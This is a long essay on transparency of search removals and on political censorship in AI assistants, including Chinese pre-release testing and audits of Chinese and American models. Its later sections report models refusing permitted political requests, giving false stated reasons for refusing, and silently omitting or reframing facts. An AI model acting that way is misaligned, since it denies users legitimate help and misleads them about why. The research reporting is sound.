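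Newspapers wrote about removals, and regulators objected. Fortune (2014) reported that after Google told *The New York Times* about five delisted articles, the *Times* published a story about them, which risked reminding readers of the people who wanted to be forgotten. In June 2015, the BBC published a list of its delisted pages. Google did not tell publishers who had made a request, but readers could guess, sometimes wrongly. When Google delisted a BBC article about Stan O'Neal, the former head of the investment bank Merrill Lynch, some people assumed that O'Neal had made the request. MarTech noted that someone who had commented on the article might equally have made it.

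IMY checked how Google had carried out the regulator's earlier orders, and in March 2020 fined it 75 million kronor, about €7 million. It also ordered Google to stop telling website owners about successful requests unless the applicant wanted it to. According to IMY's *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020), a site owner who learned of a removal could republish the page at a new address, and Google would then show it again. IMY also objected that Google's request form warned applicants about these messages, which might discourage them from applying.

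Google appealed and argued that the messages made its decisions transparent and helped expose fraudulent requests. In November 2020, the Administrative Court in Stockholm rejected this argument because Google sent the messages only after removing a link, when the court thought they no longer served a purpose. The court's reasoning is poor because a removal can be reversed. Google restored 150 links when it discovered the forged acquittal, and a message to a newspaper might have helped Google discover the forgery sooner.

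The court had a better argument, which was that Google sends these messages only after concluding that the applicant's privacy matters more, so it should not then put that privacy at risk. The court considered that the practice might affect 5,690 people. It could also draw on research that IMY had cited in its submissions, by David Erdos of Cambridge University, into how Google's messages undermined the right, according to CIPIL (2020), the research centre where Erdos works.

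Republication is a real danger with a commercial site that makes money from people's addresses or court records, but much less so with a newspaper that wants to check whether Google has delisted one of its investigations. IMY's order covers both kinds of publisher. Consulting the publisher before Google decides would meet the court's objection about timing, but it would expose even applicants whose requests Google later refuses.

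The Stockholm court reduced the fine to 52 million kronor, and an appeal court lowered it to 50 million in November 2021. Sweden's highest administrative court declined to hear the case. Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC* dates this refusal to December 2022, while Google told *The Guardian* that IMY's decision took effect in December 2023. The order applied only to searches made from Sweden, but Google stopped giving publishers everywhere the addresses of delisted pages. Google said that it disagreed with the decision but was bound by it, and that the decision matched the guidance of regulators across the EU.

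Techdirt's *Thanks To Swedish Court Ruling, Google No Longer Notifying Publishers* argued that the law would now mainly benefit people who want to bury their misdeeds. Google's figures do not support "mainly", since only about a sixth of removals concern an applicant's legal history. But publishers' objections would be most useful in those cases, and the ruling took away the information they needed to object. Google's messages had disclosed enough for publishers to contest a removal, and a regulator stopped them to protect the people they exposed. By contrast, user notice in China survived partly because it disclosed so little.

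This secrecy is incomplete. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge research showing that differences between search indexes can identify applicants. The method resembles the 2002 comparison of national Google versions, except that the researcher searches for names. If an article mentions four people, and a search from New York finds it under all four names but a search from Paris finds it under only three, the person whose name is missing in Paris probably made the request. The BBC's list made this test easier because researchers could start with the articles on it. A newspaper that wants to know which of its stories Google has delisted now has to run the same test on its whole archive, one name at a time.

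## Public records of what search engines removed

Google keeps right-to-be-forgotten requests secret to protect the people who make them, but it has sent copyright complaints to a public archive since 2002. The practice grew out of a dispute with the Church of Scientology. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), online services can avoid liability by taking material down after a copyright complaint. The church used this law to make Google delist pages of xenu.net, a site run by its critics. Google also briefly removed the site's home page, but restored it and called the removal a mistake.

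Users accused Google of censorship. In a talk transcribed by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, a Google speaker called their unhappiness "kind of reasonable" and said the company responded by linking to the removal request itself. WWRN's *Google Runs Into Copyright Dispute* reports that Google would give a copy of each complaint to Chilling Effects, an archive run by several law schools and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The archive was later renamed Lumen.

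A search for Scientology pages on xenu.net returned about 1,250 results and a notice that Google had removed six more, according to InternetNews' *Google Airs Scientology Infringement Demand*. The notice linked to the church's complaint, which had to identify the pages, so readers could copy an address from it and open a page the church wanted hidden. The dispute also prompted many people to link to xenu.net, and Google's ranking software treats links as a sign of importance.

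This notice disclosed far more than the one on google.cn. While preparing its report on China, Human Rights Watch (2006) asked Google whether it would also link removals in China to Chilling Effects, but received no formal reply.

### What an entry contains

For almost every type of demand, Google generally sends Lumen the web addresses, the country, the date and the explanation given. The other details depend on who is asking:

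| Type of demand | Name of the person or body asking | Supporting material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright or trademark | Included | Attachments and a quotation of the disputed material |
| Defamation | Usually withheld | Attachments, unless confidential |
| Other local law | Usually withheld | Attachments, unless confidential |
| Court order | Included | The order, unless confidential |
| Government agency | Included | Attachments, unless confidential |

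A notice at the bottom of an affected results page may link to the removal demand's entry in Lumen, an archive of such demands. Companies contribute to Lumen voluntarily, and Holland and Bavitz (2019), who worked on the project, explained that each company decides which types of demand and which details to share. They still considered the archive a rough guide to worldwide trends because some of the largest online services contributed.

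### What outsiders found in the log

The best-known research on Lumen's entries is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017), first published in 2016. They interviewed rights holders and online services and closely examined about 4,000 copyright notices from the archive, according to Stanford's WILMap (2016). One sample contained 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*. Both automated systems and people made mistakes, and nearly 30% of requests were of questionable validity. If that share held for all 108 million, copyright holders sent Google around 30 million doubtful requests in half a year.

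A critic writing for the University of Akron accused the researchers of overstating their findings and of proposing reforms that would disadvantage copyright owners. Another, at Nova Southeastern University, pointed out that Google had funded the study and that the researchers warned against applying results from Google's notices to all senders. That warning matters less for a history of search engines, because the researchers sampled notices sent to Google Search. "Questionable" is also a weaker finding than "unlawful", which only a court could establish. But critics who distrust the funding can open entries in Lumen and judge the notices for themselves, which they could not do with the labelled data on the right to be forgotten.

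Some demands are plainly abusive. Google says that an American woman claimed copyright in her own name to get court proceedings mentioning her hidden, and that a company asked it to remove an employee's posts about unfair treatment. Google refused both. Google's *What is a content removal request?* lists fifteen forged court orders from five countries. Two of the four supposedly Peruvian orders were presented as coming from New York, and private individuals had posed as several German courts. If a log includes the order itself, a reader can ask the court whether it issued the document.

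Lumen also helps outsiders track governments' removal demands. Darbinyan (2025) used it to follow demands by Roskomnadzor, the Russian regulator, to hide information about VPNs, from the first in February 2018 to one sent on May 29, 2025. The regulator asked Google to hide almost 100,000 links in May 2024 and another 478,000 in early June. According to TorrentFreak, Russian law forbids Google to disclose which addresses it has blocked, so the entries omit them. Outsiders can see that the state is demanding more removals but cannot check whether a particular link belongs on the list.

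### The Spanish fine

A public log can also harm people with good reason to want something removed. In May 2022, the AEPD (2022), the regulator that had handled Costeja's complaint, fined Google €10 million for sending personal data to Lumen without a legal basis and for hindering people's right to have their data erased. It was the regulator's largest fine until then, according to DAC Beachcroft's *Spanish DPA issues its highest fine to date*.

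The AEPD found that Google had sent Lumen the identities and email addresses of people who requested removals, along with their reasons and the web addresses they complained about. Google's forms gave them no way to object to this sharing. The regulator reasoned that asking for information to be removed achieves little if the request then goes into another public database.

Google's forms made the problem worse because only the one for European privacy law mentioned data protection. Someone who picked another, such as the defamation form, might unknowingly give up the protection of privacy law. Google defended the transfers as transparency, but the AEPD rejected this and ordered Google to bring its forms into line with the law, delete the data contained in erasure requests and urge Lumen to do the same.

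The AEPD was right about the email addresses, which nobody needs to study whether demands are justified. Web addresses are a harder case because outsiders cannot check a removal without them, but an address may lead to the embarrassing page and reveal who complained. The regulator restricted what the log could contain but did not shut it down, and Google still sends demands to Lumen. Google now states that it never shares contact details and usually withholds the names of people who complain of defamation, though some of these limits may predate the fine.

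### How Google counts government demands

Google's transparency report gives totals for demands from governments and courts. Google published the first figures in 2010, covering the second half of 2009. They included 59 British requests to remove content, and Google had granted about three quarters of them, according to ITPro's *Google reveals UK's censorship and snooping demands*. Google reports copyright complaints and right-to-be-forgotten requests separately, according to the company's *Our Content Removal Transparency Report for January to June 2021*.

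Every six months, Google sorts removal demands by country, product, stated reason, type of requester and outcome. The requesters include police forces, the military, courts and officials acting on their own behalf. One category is for suppression orders, which forbid discussion of the order and sometimes disclosure that it exists. For outcomes, Google separates removals required by law from removals under its own rules, and also lists items it could not find, had already removed or lacked the information to assess.

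A request is one submission from a government, and an item is one page, video or account that it names. Google's *Government requests to remove content* shows why both figures matter:

| First half of | Requests | Items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 950 | 8,351 |
| 2015 | 3,464 | 34,276 |
| 2019 | 16,947 | 270,229 |
| 2023 | 60,159 | 551,280 |
| 2024 | 40,239 | 604,741 |

Google received a third fewer removal requests in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2023, but the requests named about 10% more items. Voronoi (2026) reports about 25,000 items worldwide for the first half of 2025, but evidently means requests. Russia, South Korea and India sent the most requests in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026). India's 4,006 requests named 65,091 items, of which Google removed about a third.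 Most concerned YouTube. Across all countries, web search accounted for about 30% of requests between 2011 and mid-2024.

The reasons governments give for removal requests need careful reading. In *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data*, Maynard, who worked on the report's Greater China section for ten years, calls total volume "a blunt instrument". He notes that France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate requests that cite defamation, partly because their courts are active, while a narrower group of countries sends most of the requests that Google classes as government criticism. That distinction is also unreliable, because Google says governments also cite defamation, privacy and copyright when they want to remove political speech.

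### What the Russian totals left out

By Google's count, governments worldwide asked it to remove 387,152 items in the first half of 2022, and Russia accounted for 63% of them. Google took no action on more than 71% of Russian requests, up from roughly 10% in earlier periods. It appears to have largely stopped complying with the Russian state after the invasion of Ukraine.

But Google reports demands under Russia's VPN law separately. TorrentFreak's *Google Reveals Surge in Questionable Removal Requests From Russian Government* (2022) found 225 such requests in the same six months, covering 682,612 search links, most of which Google delisted. Including them adds less than 1% to the main total of requests but nearly triples the number of items and raises Russia's share of those items to 87%. In that period, Google refused many demands about videos and apps but hid hundreds of thousands of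 links from Russian searchers.

Informal pressure is even harder to find in these figures. FSB agents reportedly went to the home of Google's executive in Moscow and threatened her, which led to the removal of one app. That removal would add one item to the count, if Google recorded it at all, and readers could not tell from its category that threats were involved.

Removals under company rules can also hide a government's role. Google counts government requests to check whether content breaks Google's rules, but not the removals it makes every day after complaints from ordinary users. If an official used the ordinary complaint form without mentioning their job, Google probably wouldn't count the removal.

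### Whether publishing changes anything

The evidence that transparency reports change behaviour is mostly anecdotal. Government requests to Google rose more than sixtyfold between the first half of 2011 and the first half of 2023, so publishing them did not stop the increase, though it may have slowed it. The figures can at least prompt a government to answer questions. The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* included the government's response to them. Bangladesh's interim government had also begun requiring public disclosure of blocked content, but nothing indicates that Google's report was the reason.

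Google can also let a report lapse without government pressure. Van der Sar reported in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* (December 5, 2026) that the public page on copyright removals had shown the same total of 17.9 billion addresses since early May. Google was still updating the underlying data, a 16-gigabyte download that listed 21.3 billion. The page had also frozen for about five months in 2025, and Google explained neither interruption.

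By November, 54% of newly reported addresses were not in Google's index, a change visible in the raw file but not on the frozen page. Google accepts complaints about unindexed pages and blocks them in advance, so the pages never appear in results and users can't notice them disappearing.

### What AI developers publish

According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), Google, Meta and the social network X publish information on government demands to remove content. The companies designed these reports for posts, videos and links. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) covers government requests for user data and content restricted under local law, but it does not specify whether a changed answer from the company's assistant, Meta AI, would count as restricted content. Google sorts demands by product, so it could add a line for its assistant,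 Gemini. X is closely tied to xAI, the developer of Grok, but X's count of removed posts does not cover the instructions given to Grok.

OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing counts of government requests for user data by 2025. These counts would include police requests for a suspect's conversations, but not a ministry's request that a chatbot describe a massacre differently. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, still found it unclear how AI companies handle conflicts between local law and human rights, and called on them to disclose government requests that affect answers. Until they do, outsiders cannot tell whether governments make few such requests or companies do not report them.

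### What a log entry for an answer would need

An entry for an assistant could not simply list web addresses. It would have to describe a change in behaviour:

| Question | Entry for a search engine | Entry for an assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who demanded it? | The agency and its letter | The same, plus a record of any phone call or meeting |
| What did the company withhold? | A list of addresses | The subject or claim, with test questions and saved answers |
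| Where did it intervene? | The index or the results page | Training data, post-training, system prompt, filter or search tool |
| Whom does it affect? | Users in certain countries | Countries, languages, model versions and other products using the model |
| How large is the effect? | The number of links | How often the information appeared before and after the change |

Suppose a ministry orders a developer to stop its assistant from explaining why the government banned a march, and the developer adds a sentence to the system prompt to comply. A useful entry in a public record would include the ministry's letter, the added sentence and the assistant's answers to, say, twenty questions about the march, each asked 100 times before and after the change. If 90% of the earlier answers and 5% of the later ones gave the reason for the ban, readers would know how thoroughly the developer had complied.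 The developer should also test questions about other marches. If the share of answers explaining those bans fell from 90% to 60%, the developer would have withheld more than the ministry demanded.

The entry would need to include the saved answers because outsiders may be unable to repeat the test after developers replace their models. It would also need to leave out some personal details, since a test question about a named person's old conviction would publicise the conviction, as Lumen's entries could.

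Changes to the training data are harder to record this way, because there may be no earlier version of the model to compare with the new one. The developer could instead publish the rule it used to exclude documents. For post-training, it could publish the closest equivalent, which is the guidance it gave to the people or software rating the answers. Neither would reveal much if the developer had anticipated a government's wishes without receiving a demand.

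When a separate filter blocks an answer, it can also add a link to the relevant entry in the public record, as Google did for the Scientology complaint. A model that learned to omit something in post-training has no such filter. The developer would have to attach a notice to every answer on the subject, including answers with nothing missing, and users would again struggle to tell which notices mattered.

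## Chinese AI assistants, tested by the state before release

Search companies in China mostly had to guess what to remove, and officials complained when they guessed wrong. Developers of AI assistants get more guidance, and the government checks the assistants before the public can use them.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued rules for generative AI on July 10, 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules, titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language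 models originating from China* (2026). It also requires companies to make their services more transparent and their content more accurate. These duties conflict whenever an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

Under Article 17, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before release. By February 28, 2026, 796 services had completed this filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. Another 481 applications had registered with a local office, a simpler procedure open to products that run on a model someone else has already filed. Every product must display its model's name and its filing or registration number, which shows users that it has official clearance but not what its developer did to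 get it.

### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

A national standard in force since November 1, 2025 describes how to carry out the assessment. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks in generated content. Eight of them come under socialist core values, and these range from inciting subversion and harming the national image to promoting terrorism and pornography. The company prepares three sets of test questions and updates them at least once a month:

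- at least 2,000 questions that might draw out any of the 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse
- at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, its history, and its heroes and martyrs

Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the two smaller sets, one of forbidden questions and one of permitted questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.

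A developer therefore cannot pass by making the model refuse everything political. The limit on refusals counters the incentive Wu described to withhold too much. But an answer that harms the national image still fails the standard. If the model may neither refuse a question about Chinese history nor give an unflattering answer, the developer has to train it to give an acceptable one.

These refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text sets a stricter requirement that at least 90% of the model's answers be free of all 31 risks. Testers measure this on the model's raw output, before any other software processes it. Suppose a company's output filter catches every forbidden answer, but the model behind it produces one 20% of the time. Users would never see one, yet the model would fail with a score of 80%. Developers therefore have a reason to build political restrictions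 into the weights, even if a filter would be enough for their own app.

The standard also bars companies from training on a source if more than 5% of a sample from it counts as illegal or harmful, including on political grounds. Companies must suspend service to users who repeatedly enter forbidden content, so an outside researcher who asks a Chinese app hundreds of sensitive questions could lose the account.

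Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. Researchers at Georgetown University, who translated it into English, doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

### Clearing a product instead of removing a page

The CAC also intervenes after release. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". According to its report on the results in Beijing, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web pages, and other companies, including 360, had improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. The campaign thus affected both what models learned and what users could see. A new campaign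 followed in 2026. By July, the CAC had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. These totals do not separate political cases from others.

An assessment before release, unlike a search removal, leaves no web address for outsiders to log, no publisher who could object and no order to appeal. It covers answers to questions nobody has asked yet, and the developer changes the model without receiving a demand about any particular answer. The nearest equivalent to a blacklist is the company's own set of test questions, which the standard does not tell companies to disclose to users.

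Developers still have to guess what the rules forbid, because they write the test questions themselves and "harming the national image" could cover almost anything. The search engines that Villeneuve compared in 2008 did not all censor the same sites, and Chinese assistants likewise differ widely in how often they refuse to answer.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, but could not complete the set for Baidu's Ernie Bot.

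When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

They then counted answers that lacked the essential facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to mention her profession and her arrest. DeepSeek failed this test in about 22% of its responses. BaiChuan and ChatGLM failed in about 8%, which is within the 6% to 10% range of the American GPT models.

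The failures took three forms. Some answers disputed the question. When asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model responded that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that citizens should obey the law. Other answers were evasive. One about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall and praised the government for keeping the internet clean. Others were fabricated, though these may be simple errors rather than censorship. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

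Chinese models might refuse more often because they are less capable or because their developers serve a different market. To check this, Pan and Xu separately examined 30 of the questions, on less sensitive subjects that users could read about on Baidu. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so a general difference in quality cannot explain the larger gap on the rest.

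Missing training data is harder to rule out, because Chinese censors have removed much of the text about protests and dissidents, the subjects where the gap is widest. If this were the whole explanation, the Chinese models should do much better in English. They refused less in English, but the difference between the two languages was far smaller than that between Chinese and American models. However, filtering the English training data too would produce the same result.

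Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that the rules increased censorship, but ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o from 2025, so the figures describe the first Chinese assistants better than the current ones.

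The researchers also queried the models through a programming interface, so they did not measure how the apps behave. When they tried Ernie Bot's app by hand, it responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic and erasing the whole conversation from the user's history.

### Changing only the place or the purpose

Liu and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026 with a design that avoids some of these problems. They compared each model's responses to pairs of requests that differed in only one detail. A model's general caution or lack of skill would affect both responses equally.

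They wrote 216 requests from an ordinary citizen about 18 policies, such as a pension reform. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Half asked for help organising a lawful, peaceful activity, such as a petition or a boycott. The other half asked for help with research or writing that one person would do alone. Within each half, some requests supported the policy and some opposed it.

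| Request in English | Refused by four Chinese models | Refused by four American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Expressing a view alone | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Changing the setting of a request from a foreign country to China made the Chinese models 62 percentage points more likely to refuse it. For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities, it refused and recommended official channels. The American models were also more cautious about China, but by a much smaller margin.

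The Chinese models' refusal rate rose by 27 percentage points when a request asked for help organising people, and by 15 when it opposed the government. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in favour of a policy, compared with 41.7% of requests to criticise one alone. They most often refused requests to organise people against the government, at 65.7%. For non-political community events, such as a charity book drive, organising added only eight points.

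Research on Chinese social media has found that censors tolerate much criticism but delete posts that could lead to collective action. Rulers can use criticism to learn about corrupt officials and failing policies. The models follow this distinction only roughly, and by refusing so much criticism from individuals, they deprive the state of information that its censors have tended to leave online.

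In Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same as in English, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries was 42 points smaller. This is partly because the models more often deflected requests, by pointing to official channels or hedging heavily, instead of openly refusing. They did this in 23% of their Chinese answers on political requests and 2% of their English ones. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than in English. An audit that counts only refusals would underestimate how much the models withhold from Chinese speakers.

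Liu and colleagues also compared how often Chinese and American models refused political and non-political requests that were about equally harmful. The gap between the two groups was 18 points larger for political requests, but that difference could easily be chance, and it vanished when the researchers left out two of the American models. Broad comparisons by country of origin therefore depend heavily on which models are included, which is another reason to be cautious about conclusions from Pan and Xu's nine models.

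The experiment shows what triggers a refusal, but not why the models learned to refuse. AI systems did most of the scoring, though they agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample of 480 responses.

### Answers that omit or reframe

DeepSeek-R1 displays its reasoning before its answer, which gave outside researchers an unusual opportunity to look for omissions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested it in February and March 2025 by asking it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. For 12 of them, the model returned only an error message or a blank. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

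A brief apology that did not mention the topic would count among the 72, not the 12. This may partly explain why DeepSeek refused outright only 2% of the time here, compared with 36% in Pan and Xu's study. The two studies also asked about different subjects.

Like google.com in the 2002 comparison with google.fr, the displayed reasoning gave researchers a less filtered version to compare with the filtered one. They also fed the reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "government". This second comparison is less convincing, because two models can word the same ideas differently and V3 may have restrictions of its own. Both methods work only if the developer lets outsiders see the reasoning.

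Answers can also replace a sensitive fact with an official version of it. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in seven Chinese and two Western open-weight models that describe images, using pictures of subjects such as the Hong Kong protests and detention camps in Xinjiang. One answer described tanks on the avenue beside Tiananmen Square as a military parade. Another called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center".

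Four of the models were successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen:

| Model | Answers that advanced the official narrative | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% |

Unlike a refusal, a confident description of a parade gives users no reason to look elsewhere. Automated audits also tend to miss such answers. Software that searched for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but under 5% of the reframed answers.

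The trend is what one would expect from a standard that limits refusals and penalises unflattering answers. But the current standard took effect only in November 2025, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. It was developed from a technical document from February 2024, before all four releases. There is no evidence that Alibaba was responding to either the standard or the earlier document.

Other changes in the models may account for part of the increase. The newer models' answers were about four times as long as the first model's, so there were more chances for a judge to find a sentence to flag. The newer models may also have recognised more of the pictures, and a model can't give the official account of a detention camp it doesn't recognise. The four models also differ in size, and the last has a different design.

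Reframing is also hard to measure. An AI judge labelled all the answers, and even human experts often disagreed about which ones favoured the official narrative. The judge missed more than half of the cases that most of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher. Chinese models reframed about three times as often as Western ones by the main judge's count, but only 1.6 times as often by a second AI judge's count. The effect of language was more consistent, with all nine models, including the Western ones, reframing more often in Chinese than in English.

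### Restrictions that travel with the weights

Google could hide a link in Russia and still show it in Canada, but a developer cannot confine the restrictions in open weights to one country. The restrictions depend on a question's subject and language, not on the user's location. If Kimi's refusal is in its weights, somebody in Toronto who wants help with a petition in Chongqing will get the same refusal as somebody in Chongqing.

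The experiment by Liu and colleagues cannot show whether the refusals came from the models' weights or from filters in the companies' services. The image study is better evidence on this point because Yang and colleagues tested the released models, not the developers' apps. The model families they tested have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times. Many of those downloads may never have led to a product, but the models are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and other developers often build on them. Pan and Xu mention concerns that GeoGPT, a Qwen-based chatbot for geologists, had inherited Chinese censorship.

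China's pre-release testing can therefore affect people whom Chinese law does not cover, without the government asking foreign companies for anything. It only has to test the raw output of models at home, whose developers train them to pass and then publish them for everyone. Microsoft's Chinese search filters also reached users in other countries, but Microsoft could correct the fault centrally, whereas nobody can recall or update every copy of an open model.

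People who download a model can undo some of the restrictions. If they run it on their own computer, they avoid the official app's filters, and no company can erase their conversations or suspend their accounts. They can give it documents or web pages containing facts missing from its training data. Organisations with enough skill and computing power can retrain it, as outside groups did with DeepSeek-R1.

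Retraining works best against refusals, because anyone can collect the questions a model declines and write proper answers. To correct an omission, someone has to already know the missing fact and notice its absence. Most users never handle the weights. They use a finished product, and outside China its maker may not tell them which model it runs on.

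## American AI models that decline to criticise repressive governments

Several American models decline to write criticism of the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia, though no known rule or order requires their developers to prevent it. Chinese developers, by contrast, train their models under published rules. In its July 2026 study, the Oversight Board measured how often American models decline.

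In March 2026, the Board put seven requests to ten models from six developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Two requests asked for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for a justification of violence or a violent limerick. Each request named one of four targets, such as the leader or the government as a whole, in one of ten jurisdictions. Five of these (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

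The models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a figure of 45% for China. The other requests showed no such gap. For both groups of jurisdictions, the models declined to give an opinion 41% of the time and refused the violent material more than 90% of the time.

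### Large differences between models

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

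These rates are for flyers and limericks. For the overall average to reach 34%, the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, must have refused roughly two-thirds of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions. DeepSeek's two models don't explain the gap, since the averages without them are about 16% and 34%.

Most models refused requests for flyers, which could help to organise a protest, more often than requests for limericks. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese models.

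The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. The Board chose five prominent examples of repression, so its figures are weak evidence about less repressive countries. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, it estimated that the odds of refusal were between 3 and 27 times higher for jurisdictions with restrictive laws. It wrote all its requests in English and used only two templates for political criticism. It also counted neutral or flattering flyers as refusals.

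The Board queried the models through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' optional safety filters turned off and a one-line system prompt. Someone using the Claude or Gemini app might get different answers. But many companies build products on these interfaces, and their customers would be subject to a restriction that neither the customers nor the companies chose.

Meta funds the Board through a trust that it does not control, and Meta's Llama was among the models tested. The Board states that Meta had no role in the research, and Llama's results were unflattering. The Board would also like to work with AI companies, which gives it another interest. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it.

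### Why a stated reason is not a user notice

Claude Sonnet 4 refused four out of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. In one refusal it wrote that it could not make protest materials about world leaders and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump, all five against King Charles III, four of five against the president of Chile and three of five against the prime minister of Japan.

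Gemini 3 Pro also said it had a general policy against criticising world leaders when it refused to write flyers about Xi Jinping, but it wrote every flyer requested about Trump and Charles. It refused a request about the king of Thailand, saying it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws" (laws against insulting a monarch), although the request came from Australia, where no such law applied.

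Either message could pass for a user notice. The notice on google.cn was vague, but software displayed it because Google had removed a link. A language model composes its explanation as it composes the rest of its answer, by producing likely words, and those words need not match the actual cause of the refusal. A model might therefore cite a law that played no part, or cite ethics when its developer had obeyed a ministry. A user in Brisbane who asked only about Xi would have no reason to doubt the supposed policy. They would discover that it was false only if they also asked for a flyer about Trump.

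The most common reasons models give for refusing are ethical. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models justified refusing a set of requests that they mostly declined. Only 6% of the refusals cited a policy. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92% of the time, while three older models mostly gave no reason. A refusal without a reason is less helpful, but it does not mislead anyone about the cause. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites research showing that users view refusals more favourably when they come with an explanation. A false reason may therefore make users less inclined to question the refusal.

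### State media in the training data

A model can also favour a government without refusing anything. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces one way this can happen without the government contacting a developer.

The study used two collections of "state-coordinated media": 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. It then searched for five-word sequences from these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with the state's articles, which is about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular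 leaders or political institutions.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were scattered across the web, so a developer could not remove the material by excluding those sites.

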